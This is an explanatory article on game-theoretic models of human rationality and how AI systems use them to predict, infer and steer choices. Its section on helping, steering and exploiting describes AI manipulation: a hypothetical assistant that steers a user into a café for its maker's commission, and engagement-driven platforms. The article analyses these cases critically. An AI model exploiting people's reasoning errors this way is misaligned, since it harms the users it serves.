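# How an AI system's model of human rationality shapes whether it helps or exploits people

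## What is a model of human rationality, and what can an AI system do with one?

A model of human rationality describes how people choose, given what they want and believe, precisely enough to predict their choices. Economists have written such models since the nineteenth century, mostly about an imaginary person who knows all the options, foresees every consequence and picks the best. Real people do not choose like that, and since the middle of the twentieth century economists and psychologists have tried to work out how they do. Builders of AI systems now need such models too, because a program that recommends flights, drives among other cars or haggles over a price has to anticipate what people will do. A good model helps the program give people what they want, but it also makes them easier to exploit.

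### Two flatmates and one bathroom

Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a simple example, Nora and Sam share a flat with one bathroom, and each decides the night before whether to get up early or late. Sam has a train to catch, so early suits him better whatever Nora does. Nora would love to get up early and have the bathroom to herself, but she would rather sleep in than wait while Sam showers. Game theorists use numbers called payoffs to represent how much each person likes each outcome. Nora's payoff comes first in each cell.

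| | Sam gets up early | Sam gets up late |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora gets up early** | 0, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Nora gets up late** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |

A strategy is a player's plan of action. Nora's is either "early" or "late", but a strategy can also be a plan to choose at random, as when an inspector picks a few firms to audit by lot. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what she expects the others to do. If Nora is sure that Sam will be up early, her best response is to sleep in, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If she thinks he is equally likely to get up early or late, her best response is to get up early, which is worth 2.5 to her on average, while sleeping in is worth 1.5. Sleeping in becomes the better choice when she thinks the chance that Sam will be up early is above two thirds.

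A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. In the flat, only one pair of choices passes this test, with Nora late and Sam early. But a game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be bad for every player. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, describes two merging firms that each prefer their own computer system but want above all to use the same one. Their game has two equilibria, one for each system. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gains by informing on the other. The only equilibrium is for both to inform, and both then spend longer in jail than if they had kept quiet.

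*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) separates two requirements for reaching equilibrium. Nora has to choose well given her beliefs about Sam, and those beliefs have to be right. The second requirement is harder to meet. After a month of shared mornings she will know his habits, and both theory and experiments suggest that this kind of experience tends to bring people to equilibrium. On the first morning she has only her own reasoning to go on. If she puts herself in Sam's place, she will remember the train. If she treats his choice as a coin toss instead, she gets up early, finds the door locked and ends up with 0.

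Such mistakes are common. In the experiments that Crawford and colleagues survey, people's first responses to an unfamiliar game often depart from equilibrium in systematic ways, and Holt and Roth note that in some games equilibrium still predicts behavior poorly even after people have practiced. People can also err by expecting others to be more rational than they are. For example, adults have to teach children to look both ways before crossing a one-way street, because children assume nobody will drive the wrong way.

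Bounded rationality means choosing with limited reasoning, attention or information, so that choices depart from the best available ones. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent that has only the information and computing power of real living creatures. Limited reasoning can be sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a strict theory of rationality would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models are attempts to quantify such limits.

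### From wants and beliefs to choices

An AI system's human model is the part that predicts what a person will do, given what she wants and believes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write it as a function π(a | s; θ). The function gives the probability of each action a open to a person in situation s, where θ stands for what she wants. For Nora, θ would be her payoffs, and a full description of s would include what she believes about Sam. The output might be "early, 80 per cent; late, 20 per cent". The model needs her beliefs as well as her payoffs because, with the same payoffs, she makes the opposite choice once she remembers the train. It gives probabilities because people do not choose the same way every time.

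Hong and colleagues distinguish two such functions, one for how the person really chooses and one for how the system assumes she does. The distance between them measures the model's accuracy. A system that assumed Nora was a perfect reasoner would put nearly all the probability on "late" and would be wrong on most mornings.

A system can run this mapping forwards to predict a choice. Autonomous cars are the standard example. Dragan (2017) observes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that these cars typically treat people as moving obstacles and stay out of their way, so they may never manage to merge on a highway or may get stuck at a four-way stop. A car with a human model can instead estimate what the driver in the next lane will do if it edges towards her. She will brake if she is paying attention and carry on if she is distracted.

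A model of human rationality can be run backwards to estimate what a person wants from what they choose. Cognitive scientists call this inverse modelling, and AI researchers call it reward inference. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example, a flight-booking assistant that is never told what its user likes. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the simulated user preferred. An ideal assistant starts by treating 624 possible users, each with different tastes, as equally likely. If the user chooses a four-hour direct flight at $750 over a ten-hour flight with two stops at $100, the assistant lowers the probability of every set of tastes that does not fit the choice, raises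 the rest in proportion, and carries the result into the next round. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence. The ideal assistant picked the user's favourite flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Human volunteers in the same role went from 39 to 47 per cent.

The ideal assistant's assumptions about how the simulated users choose were correct, an advantage that no real assistant has. A system with wrong assumptions can misread what people want. Suppose it sees Nora waiting outside the bathroom at six in the morning. If it models people as always thinking things through, it has to conclude that she wanted to wait in the corridor. It can conclude that she wanted the bathroom and made a mistake only if its model allows for people forgetting about their flatmates.

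The remaining use is steering, which means choosing one's own actions to change what a person does. If an online shop's software predicts that hurried customers buy from the top row, it largely decides what they buy by choosing what goes there. Dragan gives the general method, in simplified notation here. Let h(r) be the action that the human model predicts in response to the system's action r, and let R measure how good the combined result is by the system's standard. The system then picks the r that maximizes R(r, h(r)). For the shop, r is the layout and h(r) is the predicted purchase. R could be the customer's satisfaction or the profit on the sale, and the calculation is the same for both.

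### Equations, data and language models

Models of humans come from different sources, which affects how easy they are to check. Some are written out explicitly. The drone in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) plans around a walking person using an equation that includes her destination and a single number for how closely she will follow the direct route there. When that number is zero, the equation describes someone who moves at random. An engineer who doubts an assumption in the equation can find it and change it.

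Other models come from data. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) distinguishes techniques that learn a pattern of behaviour from feedback from those that represent beliefs and biases directly. A large collection of human choices can replace much of the theory a model would otherwise need. One such collection covers more than 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Fairly simple machine-learning programs trained on it modelled the choices well. Many systems combine the approaches. The driver model in Dragan's merging car is an equation, but its description of what drivers want comes from recordings of people driving.

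Language models contain what Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, call an implicit model of human decision-making. Nobody set out to train this model or wrote it down, so researchers have to reconstruct it by experiment, much as psychologists do with people. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that in the flight task, language models without special training often assume everybody wants the cheapest option. The eight models from 2024 and 2025 that Qiu and colleagues tested ended the five rounds with between 37 and 58 per cent correct, and most hardly improved after the first round.

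Training can change an implicit picture, however. Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models to imitate the ideal assistant, including its early wrong guesses. The final-round accuracy of one of them, Google's Gemma 2 9B, rose from 37 to 76 per cent. Imitating the ideal assistant's educated guesses worked better than imitating an assistant that already knew the right answers.

### Helping, steering and exploiting

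Helping a person means acting so that she gets more of what she herself wants. A system can do this without steering her, for example by carrying out a request, but steering can also help and is sometimes the only practical way to do so. Dragan describes a robot arm that hands people an object they then have to put down somewhere else. People tend to grasp it in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if they will have to twist an arm or change grip to put it down. The robot predicts this short-sighted grasp and holds the object so that the comfortable grasp is also a good one for putting it down. It uses a limit in people's reasoning to their benefit.

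Exploitation is steering that gains from a person's reasoning errors and leaves her worse off. Dragan's merging car steers another driver for its own benefit without exploiting her. It pulls in front of her because its model predicts that she will slow down. In a driving simulator, planning this way scored significantly better, by the car's own measure, than treating her as an obstacle. The maneuver may be rude, and she may lose a little time, but she has made no error, since braking is her best response to a car that is already moving into her lane. A platform whose design and recommendations keep people scrolling after they want to stop comes much closer to exploitation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts this as harm even when an evening's loss is only an undone load of laundry, because the losses add up over the years.

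Steering people is not good or bad in itself. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), autonomous cars influence the human drivers around them so that the road carries traffic more efficiently. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues regard influence as often necessary for people and robots to get along, but harmful when nobody regulates it. For instance, cars that keep cutting in may make the drivers around them more aggressive. They also found that people adapt, so a trick that works in the first few encounters stops working later, and an initially accurate human model goes out of date.

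Exploitation in this sense can be unintentional. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm separately, and notes that a system able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards depend on what those people do. Researchers disagree about when influence becomes manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes manipulation by its covert steering towards a hidden objective.

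Finally, suppose the flat has a voice assistant that has learned that Nora plans her mornings without considering Sam. The evening before, the assistant can mention that Sam has a train to catch. Nora then sleeps in, and her payoff is 2 instead of 0. Or, if its maker earns a commission from the café downstairs, the assistant can offer to set an early alarm and then suggest breakfast when she is standing outside a locked door with half an hour to wait. Both plans rely on the same correct prediction. An assistant that mistook Nora for a perfect reasoner would find neither, because it would expect her to sleep in anyway. A more accurate human model makes both plans possible, which leaves open whether it makes help or exploitation more likely.

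## How do level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models describe a choice?

To predict that Nora will end up in the corridor, the voice assistant needs a rule that turns her payoffs into a choice. Nash equilibrium, which assumes perfect choices and correct beliefs, predicts that she will sleep in. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models allow her beliefs to be wrong. Quantal response equilibrium assumes her beliefs are correct but allows mistakes in her choices, while quantal level-k allows both wrong beliefs and mistaken choices.

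### Reasoning a fixed number of steps

The differences between the models are clearer in a group game than in the flat example. Everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play it. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a similar newspaper contest, in which readers had to pick the faces they expected other readers to pick.

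The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Nagel proves this by considering the highest number that anyone might guess. If it is above zero, two thirds of the average must be lower, so the player who guessed it could improve her chances with a smaller number. Ruling out guesses in rounds gives the same result. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everybody knows that, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4, then above 29.6, and so on. It takes twelve rounds to get below 1, and in each round a player has to trust that the others have completed the one before.

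Level-k players stop much sooner, and they start from a guess about what unthinking people do:

P₀(a) = 1/n

Pₖ(a) = 1 if a is the best response to Pₖ₋₁, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, 2, 3 …

Here Pₖ(a) is the probability that a level-k player chooses action a, and n is the number of available actions. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. When several actions are equally good, the player picks among them at random. Crawford and colleagues credit the model to Nagel and to Stahl and Wilson's *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994).

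In the guessing game, random guesses average 50. Level 1 therefore guesses ⅔ × 50 = 33.3, level 2 guesses ⅔ × 33.3 = 22.2, and level 3 guesses ⅔ × 22.2 = 14.8. In general, level k guesses 50 × (⅔)ᵏ. This formula ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. In a group of 15, a level-1 player who allowed for that effect would guess 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that people tried to do this.

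In the flat, a level-1 Nora assumes Sam is equally likely to get up early or sleep in, so she gets up early. A level-2 Nora assumes Sam is a level-1 player who thinks the same about her. Getting up early is still better for him, so she expects him to be in the bathroom and sleeps in. At every higher level she also sleeps in, as she would in the equilibrium, though she hasn't worked the equilibrium out. Such matches with equilibrium play are common in simple games, so an observer often cannot tell a level-2 player from a perfect reasoner until the game gets harder.

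To predict how a whole population will behave, a modeller also needs the share of people at each level and some allowance for mistakes. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) defines a version with only levels 0, 1 and 2. In it, a fraction εₖ of level-k players fail to choose the best response and instead pick any other action with equal probability, but no player expects others to make such mistakes.

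### Expecting a mixture of people

Level-k beliefs have an odd property. A level-5 player has thought harder than a level-2 player, but she is convinced that everyone in the room is at level 4, which is further from the truth. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed an alternative in which each player expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

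f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

In this formula, f(k) is the share of people at level k, τ (tau) is the average level, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k, with 0! = 1. The ratio of each level's share to the share one level below is τ/k, which shrinks as k grows. Camerer and colleagues chose the formula for this property because each extra step of reasoning strains working memory more than the last, so fewer and fewer people should take it. In four of the five data sets they checked, the formula, with τ as its only adjustable number, fitted almost as well as a model with a separate share for each level up to 7.

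A level-k player knows the relative shares of the people below her and ignores everyone else. Her belief about the proportion at level h is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h below k, and 0 for all other h.

She then chooses the best response to that mixture. The model assumes that no player imagines others at her own level, partly because people tend to overrate their relative skill and partly because this keeps the model easy to solve. A player who allowed for equals would have to work out what they expect of her, which would bring back the circular reasoning of equilibrium.

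Camerer and colleagues recommend τ = 1.5. At that value there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses ⅔ × 40 = 26.7. A level-3 player expects levels 0, 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 1.125, or 28, 41 and 31 per cent. She expects an average of 35.9 and guesses 23.9. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for τ = 0.55, which is in the range that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate.

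| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 1.5 | Share of people, τ = 1.5 | Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 0.55 | Share of people, τ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22.3% | 50 on average | 57.7% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.5% | 33.3 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25.1% | 29.4 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 12.6% | 28.5 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 28.4 | 0.2% |
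| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 | 1.4% | 28.3 | under 0.1% |

As the level rises, level-k guesses approach zero, while cognitive hierarchy guesses level off. A level-5 cognitive hierarchy player already takes nearly the whole population into account, so a level-6 player's guess is almost the same.

### The best guess against a whole room

Suppose that an AI system joins a large group of these people. It does not belong to any level and can take the whole population into account. With τ = 1.5, it multiplies each guess by the share of people who make it:

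0.223 × 50 + 0.335 × 33.3 + 0.251 × 26.7 + 0.126 × 23.9 + 0.047 × 22.8 + 0.019 × 22.4 ≈ 33.5

The last term covers everyone from level 5 up. Two thirds of 33.5 is 22.3, so the system should guess about 22. With τ = 0.55, more than half the people guess at random, so the average rises to 42.5 and the best guess to about 28.

A system that assumes common rationality (everyone is rational, knows that everyone else is, and so on without end) guesses 0 and loses to almost everybody. If the target is 22.3, any guess above 0 and below 44.6 is closer than 0, and that includes the guess of every player who thought even one step ahead. The system's reasoning is valid, but it starts from a wrong assumption about how the other players think.

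An error in τ can also make the system lose the game. If it assumes 1.5 and the true value is 0.55, it overestimates how many steps the players think. It guesses 22.3 when the target is 28.3, missing by 6, and loses to the level-1 players, who think one step, guess 33.3 and miss by only 5. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the best guess was about 25, between 22.3 and 28.3.

The choice between level-k and cognitive hierarchy makes less difference here. If the people in the room make the level-k guesses in the table, with the same Poisson shares, their average is 50 × e^(−τ/3). The best guess, two-thirds of that average, is 20.2 for τ = 1.5 and 27.7 for τ = 0.55. Both are within about two points of the cognitive hierarchy answers.

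In other games the two models make different predictions. Camerer and colleagues analyse one in which many firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a fraction d of them. Entrants earn 1 if they all fit and 0 if they do not, and a firm that stays out earns 0.5 for certain. Level-1 firms expect half the others to enter, so they enter when d is above one half. In a level-k model, level-2 firms expect all the others to behave like level-1 firms, so they enter when d is below one half, and level-3 firms enter when it is above one half. With levels 0 to 2 in the proportions for τ = 1.5, 55 per cent of firms enter any market with d above one half, and 45 per cent enter any market with d below one half, whether it has room for a twentieth of the firms or almost half.

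Under the cognitive hierarchy model, level-2 firms enter when they expect the other firms to leave some demand unmet. When d is below one half, they expect only the random entrants, a fifth of all firms, to enter, so they enter if d exceeds 0.2. When d is above one half, they expect four fifths of firms to enter, so they enter only if d exceeds 0.8. Total entry therefore rises in steps with demand, from 14 per cent to 45, 55 and 86 per cent. A system would give a firm very different advice on whether to enter depending on which of the two models it used.

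The number of players can also change what a system should do. With two players in the guessing game, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 50 and 60, two thirds of the average is 36.7, which is closer to 50. A guess of 0 therefore cannot lose, so the system that assumes perfect rationality and guesses 0 does as well as possible whether or not its opponent is rational.

### Making costly mistakes less often

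In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players above level 0 pick the best response to their beliefs, even when it is only slightly better than the other options. Real choices shift more gradually as the difference between options grows. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace models of this pattern to psychologists, including Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s, who studied how people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder. People are nearly always right when the difference is large and make more mistakes as it shrinks.

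Luce's simplest rule sets the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total expected payoff across all options. If two actions have expected payoffs of 2 and 1, a person takes the better one two thirds of the time. The rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and the probabilities change if both payoffs rise by the same amount. With payoffs of 12 and 11, a person takes the better action only 52 per cent of the time, though the gap is still 1.

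The logit quantal response avoids both problems by using exponentials:

P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(b))

P(a) is the probability that a person chooses action a, u(a) is her expected payoff from it given her beliefs, and exp(x) is e to the power x. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b open to her and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The precision λ (lambda) sets how strongly her choices follow payoff differences. AI researchers who apply the formula to a person's actions call it Boltzmann rationality.

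With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−λx)), where x is the gap between their payoffs. On the first morning, Nora thinks Sam is equally likely to choose either option, so getting up early is better for her by 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. With λ = 1, she gets up early with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. The probability is 0.55 with λ = 0.2 and 0.88 with λ = 2. At λ = 0 she is equally likely to get up early or not, and as λ grows her choice approaches the best response.

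Widening the gap in value between the options has the same effect as raising λ. With λ fixed at 1, Nora would take the better option 88 per cent of the time if it were worth 2 more, but only 52 per cent if it were worth 0.1 more. The model therefore predicts which mistakes a person is more likely to make, as well as how many. In the level-k model above, a player who slips is as likely to choose a disastrous action as the second-best one.

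### When everyone allows for everyone's mistakes

The logit formula takes Nora's beliefs about Sam as an input. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that these beliefs are correct, including about how often Sam makes mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the actual choice probabilities of the others. These probabilities are a fixed point, meaning that putting them into the formula gives the same probabilities back.

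Let p be the probability that Nora gets up early and q the probability that Sam does. Getting up early is worth 5(1 − q) to her and sleeping in is worth 2q + (1 − q), so early is better by 4 − 6q. For Sam, early is better by 3 − 2p. With λ = 1 for both, the equilibrium has to satisfy two equations at once:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 6q)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 2p)))

One way to solve them is to start with any value of p and keep substituting. Starting with p = 0.5 gives q = 0.88, which gives p = 0.22, then q = 0.93, then p = 0.17. The values settle at p = 0.167 and q = 0.935. Nora gets up early on about one morning in six, partly because she slips and partly because Sam's slips make it a little less foolish. With λ = 3 for both, she does so on about one morning in 400.

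McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists in games of this kind, and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. A game may have several logit equilibria for the same λ, and modellers usually follow the one that changes continuously as λ rises from zero.

The same precision of 1 gives 73 per cent when Nora treats Sam as a coin toss and 17 per cent when she understands him perfectly. When an assistant predicts her choice on the first morning, its assumption about her beliefs matters far more than the noise. Crawford and colleagues doubt that people reason their way to a quantal response equilibrium. They argue that if finding an ordinary equilibrium is hard, finding one in which every player also accounts for every other player's errors is "doubly taxing". The objection is weaker if players reach the equilibrium through experience, since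 Nora can learn how often Sam oversleeps without calculating the equilibrium.

### Joining limited steps and payoff-sensitive mistakes

Stahl and Wilson had already joined limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors in 1994, a year before McKelvey and Palfrey's paper. Their follow-up, *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), sorts people by what they expect of others and by how well they can find the best choice given those expectations. Wright and Leyton-Brown call the 1994 model quantal level-k. It has three levels:

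- Level 0 chooses at random.
- Level 1 gives a quantal response to level 0, with precision λ₁.
- Level 2 gives a quantal response, with precision λ₂, to level-1 players whom she believes to have precision λ₁₍₂₎.

The overall prediction is α₀P₀(a) + α₁P₁(a) + α₂P₂(a), where α₀, α₁ and α₂ are the shares of people at each level. The shares add up to 1, so there are five numbers to estimate: two shares and the three precisions.

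The model includes λ₁₍₂₎ because a level-2 player may misjudge how careful other people are. Suppose all three precisions are 1. A level-2 Nora expects a level-1 Sam to get up early 88 per cent of the time, since his payoff gap is 2, and she gets up early herself 22 per cent of the time. If she thinks he is more erratic, with λ₁₍₂₎ = 0.5, she expects him to get up early only 73 per cent of the time and does so herself 40 per cent of the time, although her own precision is still 1. Stahl and Wilson read a low λ₁₍₂₎ as a sign that she also expects some level-0 players among the others, which brings her beliefs close to those of a cognitive hierarchy player.

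With all precisions at 1 and a third of people at each level, the predicted chance that someone in Nora's position chooses early is (50 + 73 + 22) / 3, or about 48 per cent. No one in that population is likely to behave like the average. An assistant that has just met its user has no better estimate than this average, but after watching a few of her choices it could work out which level best describes her.

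Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, showed that the cognitive hierarchy model is a limiting case of a quantal response model. In their quantal response model, each person has her own λ, which measures her skill, and underestimates the skill of others. It becomes the cognitive hierarchy model when one group of players chooses at random and everyone else is perfectly precise but still underestimates others.

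### What level-0 players do

All the calculations above depend on assumptions that the theory does not supply. For models with levels, the main assumption is how a level-0 player behaves. Camerer and colleagues describe random choice at level 0 as a "placeholder". It also gives every action some chance of occurring, so a single unexpected choice in the data doesn't rule out an otherwise good model.

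According to Crawford and colleagues, few people, if any, choose like a level-0 player. Level 0 may exist only as a level-1 player's idea of the people she faces. Its behaviour still matters because every higher level builds on it. If level-0 players in the guessing game guessed 100, levels 1, 2 and 3 would guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, twice what they would guess with the usual starting point of 50. Nagel had a reason to prefer 50. In a version where the target was four thirds of the average, starting from 100 would have led every player above level 0 to guess 100 immediately, and few people did.

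A level-1 player's choice can also depend on whether she assumes that random level-0 players choose independently. Suppose two or more people each choose between a safe option that pays x and a joint project that pays 1 if everybody joins and nothing otherwise. If a level-1 player has one partner and assumes he tosses a coin, she joins if x is below one half. If she has two partners and assumes they toss separate coins, the chance that both join is one quarter, so she joins only if x is below one quarter. Crawford's *Strategic Thinking* (2024) reports limited evidence that most people think of a group more like a single representative person. A level-1 player who pictured both partners tossing one shared coin would still join at any x below one half.

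The assumption that level-0 players choose at random is least convincing when options have striking labels. Somebody hiding an object in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A will notice the B. In a 2007 model by Crawford and Iriberri, level-0 players therefore favour eye-catching options, and the model could account for behaviour in such hide-and-seek games. Wolff (2017) then ran four experiments to measure which options people find eye-catching. When any of these measurements replaced the model's assumptions, it no longer explained the behaviour. A modified version, in which players follow the eye-catching option only when payoffs are equal, fitted hide-and-seek well but failed in a game where both players try to avoid choosing the same option. A modeller who is free to pick level 0 after seeing the data can make the model look better than it is, and independent measurements like Wolff's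 are a way to check for this.

### How large λ is, and in what units

The precision λ is meaningful only relative to the units of the payoffs. Suppose one job pays a euro more than another, people choose it 73 per cent of the time, and λ = 1 fits those choices when payoffs are in euros. If the modeller switches to cents, the gap becomes 100, and the same λ puts the probability of choosing the better-paid job at practically 100 per cent. To keep the prediction at 73 per cent, λ has to fall to 0.01. From choices alone, a modeller can infer only the product of λ and the payoff gap.

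It is easy to adjust the model for a change of units, but harder to adjust it for a change in stakes. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the logit probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every payoff by the same number changes them. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that this is awkward in theory, because payoff numbers have no natural scale and doubling them all describes the same preferences. The effect of scale makes sense only if people are more careful when more is at stake. They may well be, but probably not in strict proportion. A system that had learned λ from one-euro choices would predict that people almost never choose a mortgage that costs 1,000 euros too much.

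The modeller also chooses a distribution for the errors. The logit formula assumes that people misjudge each payoff by a random amount with a particular distribution, and other distributions give other formulas. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that with enough freedom in choosing the distribution, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game, so no experiment could refute it. Goeree and colleagues explain how. For example, if action A pays 1 and action B pays 2, people might judge B correctly but overrate A by 2 nine times out of ten and underrate it by 18 one time in ten. The errors for A average zero, yet people choose A, the worse action, 90 per cent of the time.

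Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses such errors in practice. If the errors for all actions come independently from the same distribution, people must choose the better of two options at least half the time, and they cannot choose it less often as the gap between the options grows. Data can contradict either prediction, which answers the charge that the model is empty. Crawford's complaint remains that the model's fit depends heavily on the exact distribution, and theory gives little guidance on which distribution to use. Modellers mostly use the logit because it is customary and tends to fit.

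## How well do these models predict what people do?

The user of each model can choose what level-0 players do, how large λ is and what distribution the errors follow, so a good fit to choices already collected is weak evidence for the model. Better evidence comes from tests that a model could fail, such as predicting choices in games it was not fitted to, or a series of decisions by the same person. In these tests, the models predict the first choices of large groups far better than Nash equilibrium does, but they are much less reliable at predicting what a particular person will do.

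### Guesses that cluster

Nagel ran the guessing game with several targets, including one half and two thirds of the average. The level-k model predicts that guesses will cluster at 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 when the target is two thirds, and at 25, 12.5 and 6.3 when it is one half. Crawford and colleagues compare Nagel's sessions with two later sets of experiments, one of which drew more than 7,500 volunteers through the *Financial Times* and two other newspapers. Few people's first guess was the equilibrium. Their guesses peaked at the values for levels 1 to 3, and the peaks moved with the target. People who aimed for the equilibrium and sometimes slipped would not produce this pattern, and quantal response equilibrium does not predict it with any reasonable distribution of errors.

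However, a single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it. A level-2 player guesses 22.2 because she expects others to guess 33.3. Another player might rule out every guess above 66.7, since no sensible player would make one, then take the midpoint of the remaining range and multiply it by two thirds. She also arrives at 22.2, but by considering what rational people would never do, while the level-2 player considered only what a slightly naive person would do. In other games, these two ways of thinking lead to different choices.

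### What people look up before they guess

*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) describes an experiment designed to tell such rules apart. Each person played 16 guessing games, each with a new anonymous partner, and didn't learn the results. Each player had her own target and her own lower and upper limits on her guess, and she earned more the closer her guess came to her target times her partner's guess. In an example from Crawford and colleagues, player A has a target of 0.7 and must guess between 300 and 500, while player B has a target of 1.5 and must guess between 100 and 900.

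| | Player A's guess | Player B's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 350 | 600 |
| Level 2 | 420 | 525 |
| Level 3 | 367.5 | 630 |
| Nash equilibrium | 500 | 750 |

If player A is level-1, A expects B to guess 500 on average, the midpoint of B's range, and guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. If A is level-2, A expects B to guess 600, as a level-1 player B would, and guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. The players would need 22 rounds of ruling out bad guesses to find the equilibrium this way.

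A player who ruled out her partner's senseless guesses and took the midpoint of the rest would guess 420 as player A, like a level-2 player, but 600 as player B, like a level-1 player. One game therefore isn't enough to identify her rule, but 16 games with different limits and targets are. Each game also allows hundreds of possible guesses, so she is very unlikely to match a rule repeatedly by luck.

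Of the 88 people in the main experiment, 43 guessed within half a point of what the same rule predicted in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty of them matched level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. This is strong evidence that some people reason in the way the level-k model describes, but weaker evidence about everyone else. After a further statistical check, Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 unclassified, mostly because those people's guesses showed no discernible structure.

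In one version of the experiment, the researchers hid the limits and targets until a player asked for them, and studied what people looked up. A level-1 player needs only her own target and her partner's limits. A level-2 player also needs her partner's target and her own limits, because her partner's guess depends on them. According to Crawford and colleagues, people's searches generally supported the levels suggested by their guesses. The searches also favoured level-k over the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players above level 1 would have to look up more than people did.

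Thinking in levels seems to come naturally to some people. In a related experiment, the researchers taught 19 people to rule out their partner's senseless guesses, tested them on the method and paid them for using it. Seven still ended up playing like level-2 players.

Other evidence makes it less clear that beliefs drive choices in the way the model assumes. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games and state what they expected their partners to do. Most of their choices were close to those of a level-1 player, who expects her partner to choose at random, but most people's stated beliefs were close to those of a level-2 player, who expects her partner to think one step ahead. A human model can therefore predict a choice correctly and still be wrong about the belief behind it. An assistant that warned such a person that her partner was likely to think ahead might only repeat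 what she already believed.

### Ten data sets and unseen games

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the main models on ten published data sets, which together contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They randomly divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and scored it on the tenth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test, then ran the whole procedure nine more times with new divisions.

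A model's score was the probability it gave to the choices people made. If a model gives Nora an 80 per cent chance of getting up early and a 20 per cent chance of sleeping in, then getting up early multiplies its score by 0.8 and sleeping in multiplies it by 0.2. This test is stricter than checking whether the model picked the most popular action, because a model does well only if its percentages are about right.

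Nash equilibrium fails this test because a single choice that has no chance of occurring in any equilibrium brings the score to zero, and somebody made such a choice in 82 per cent of the games. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a fixed chance that a player ignores the equilibrium and picks at random. The model fit best when this chance was well over one half, so it treated most choices as random. It still predicted worse than every behavioural model on eight of the ten data sets.

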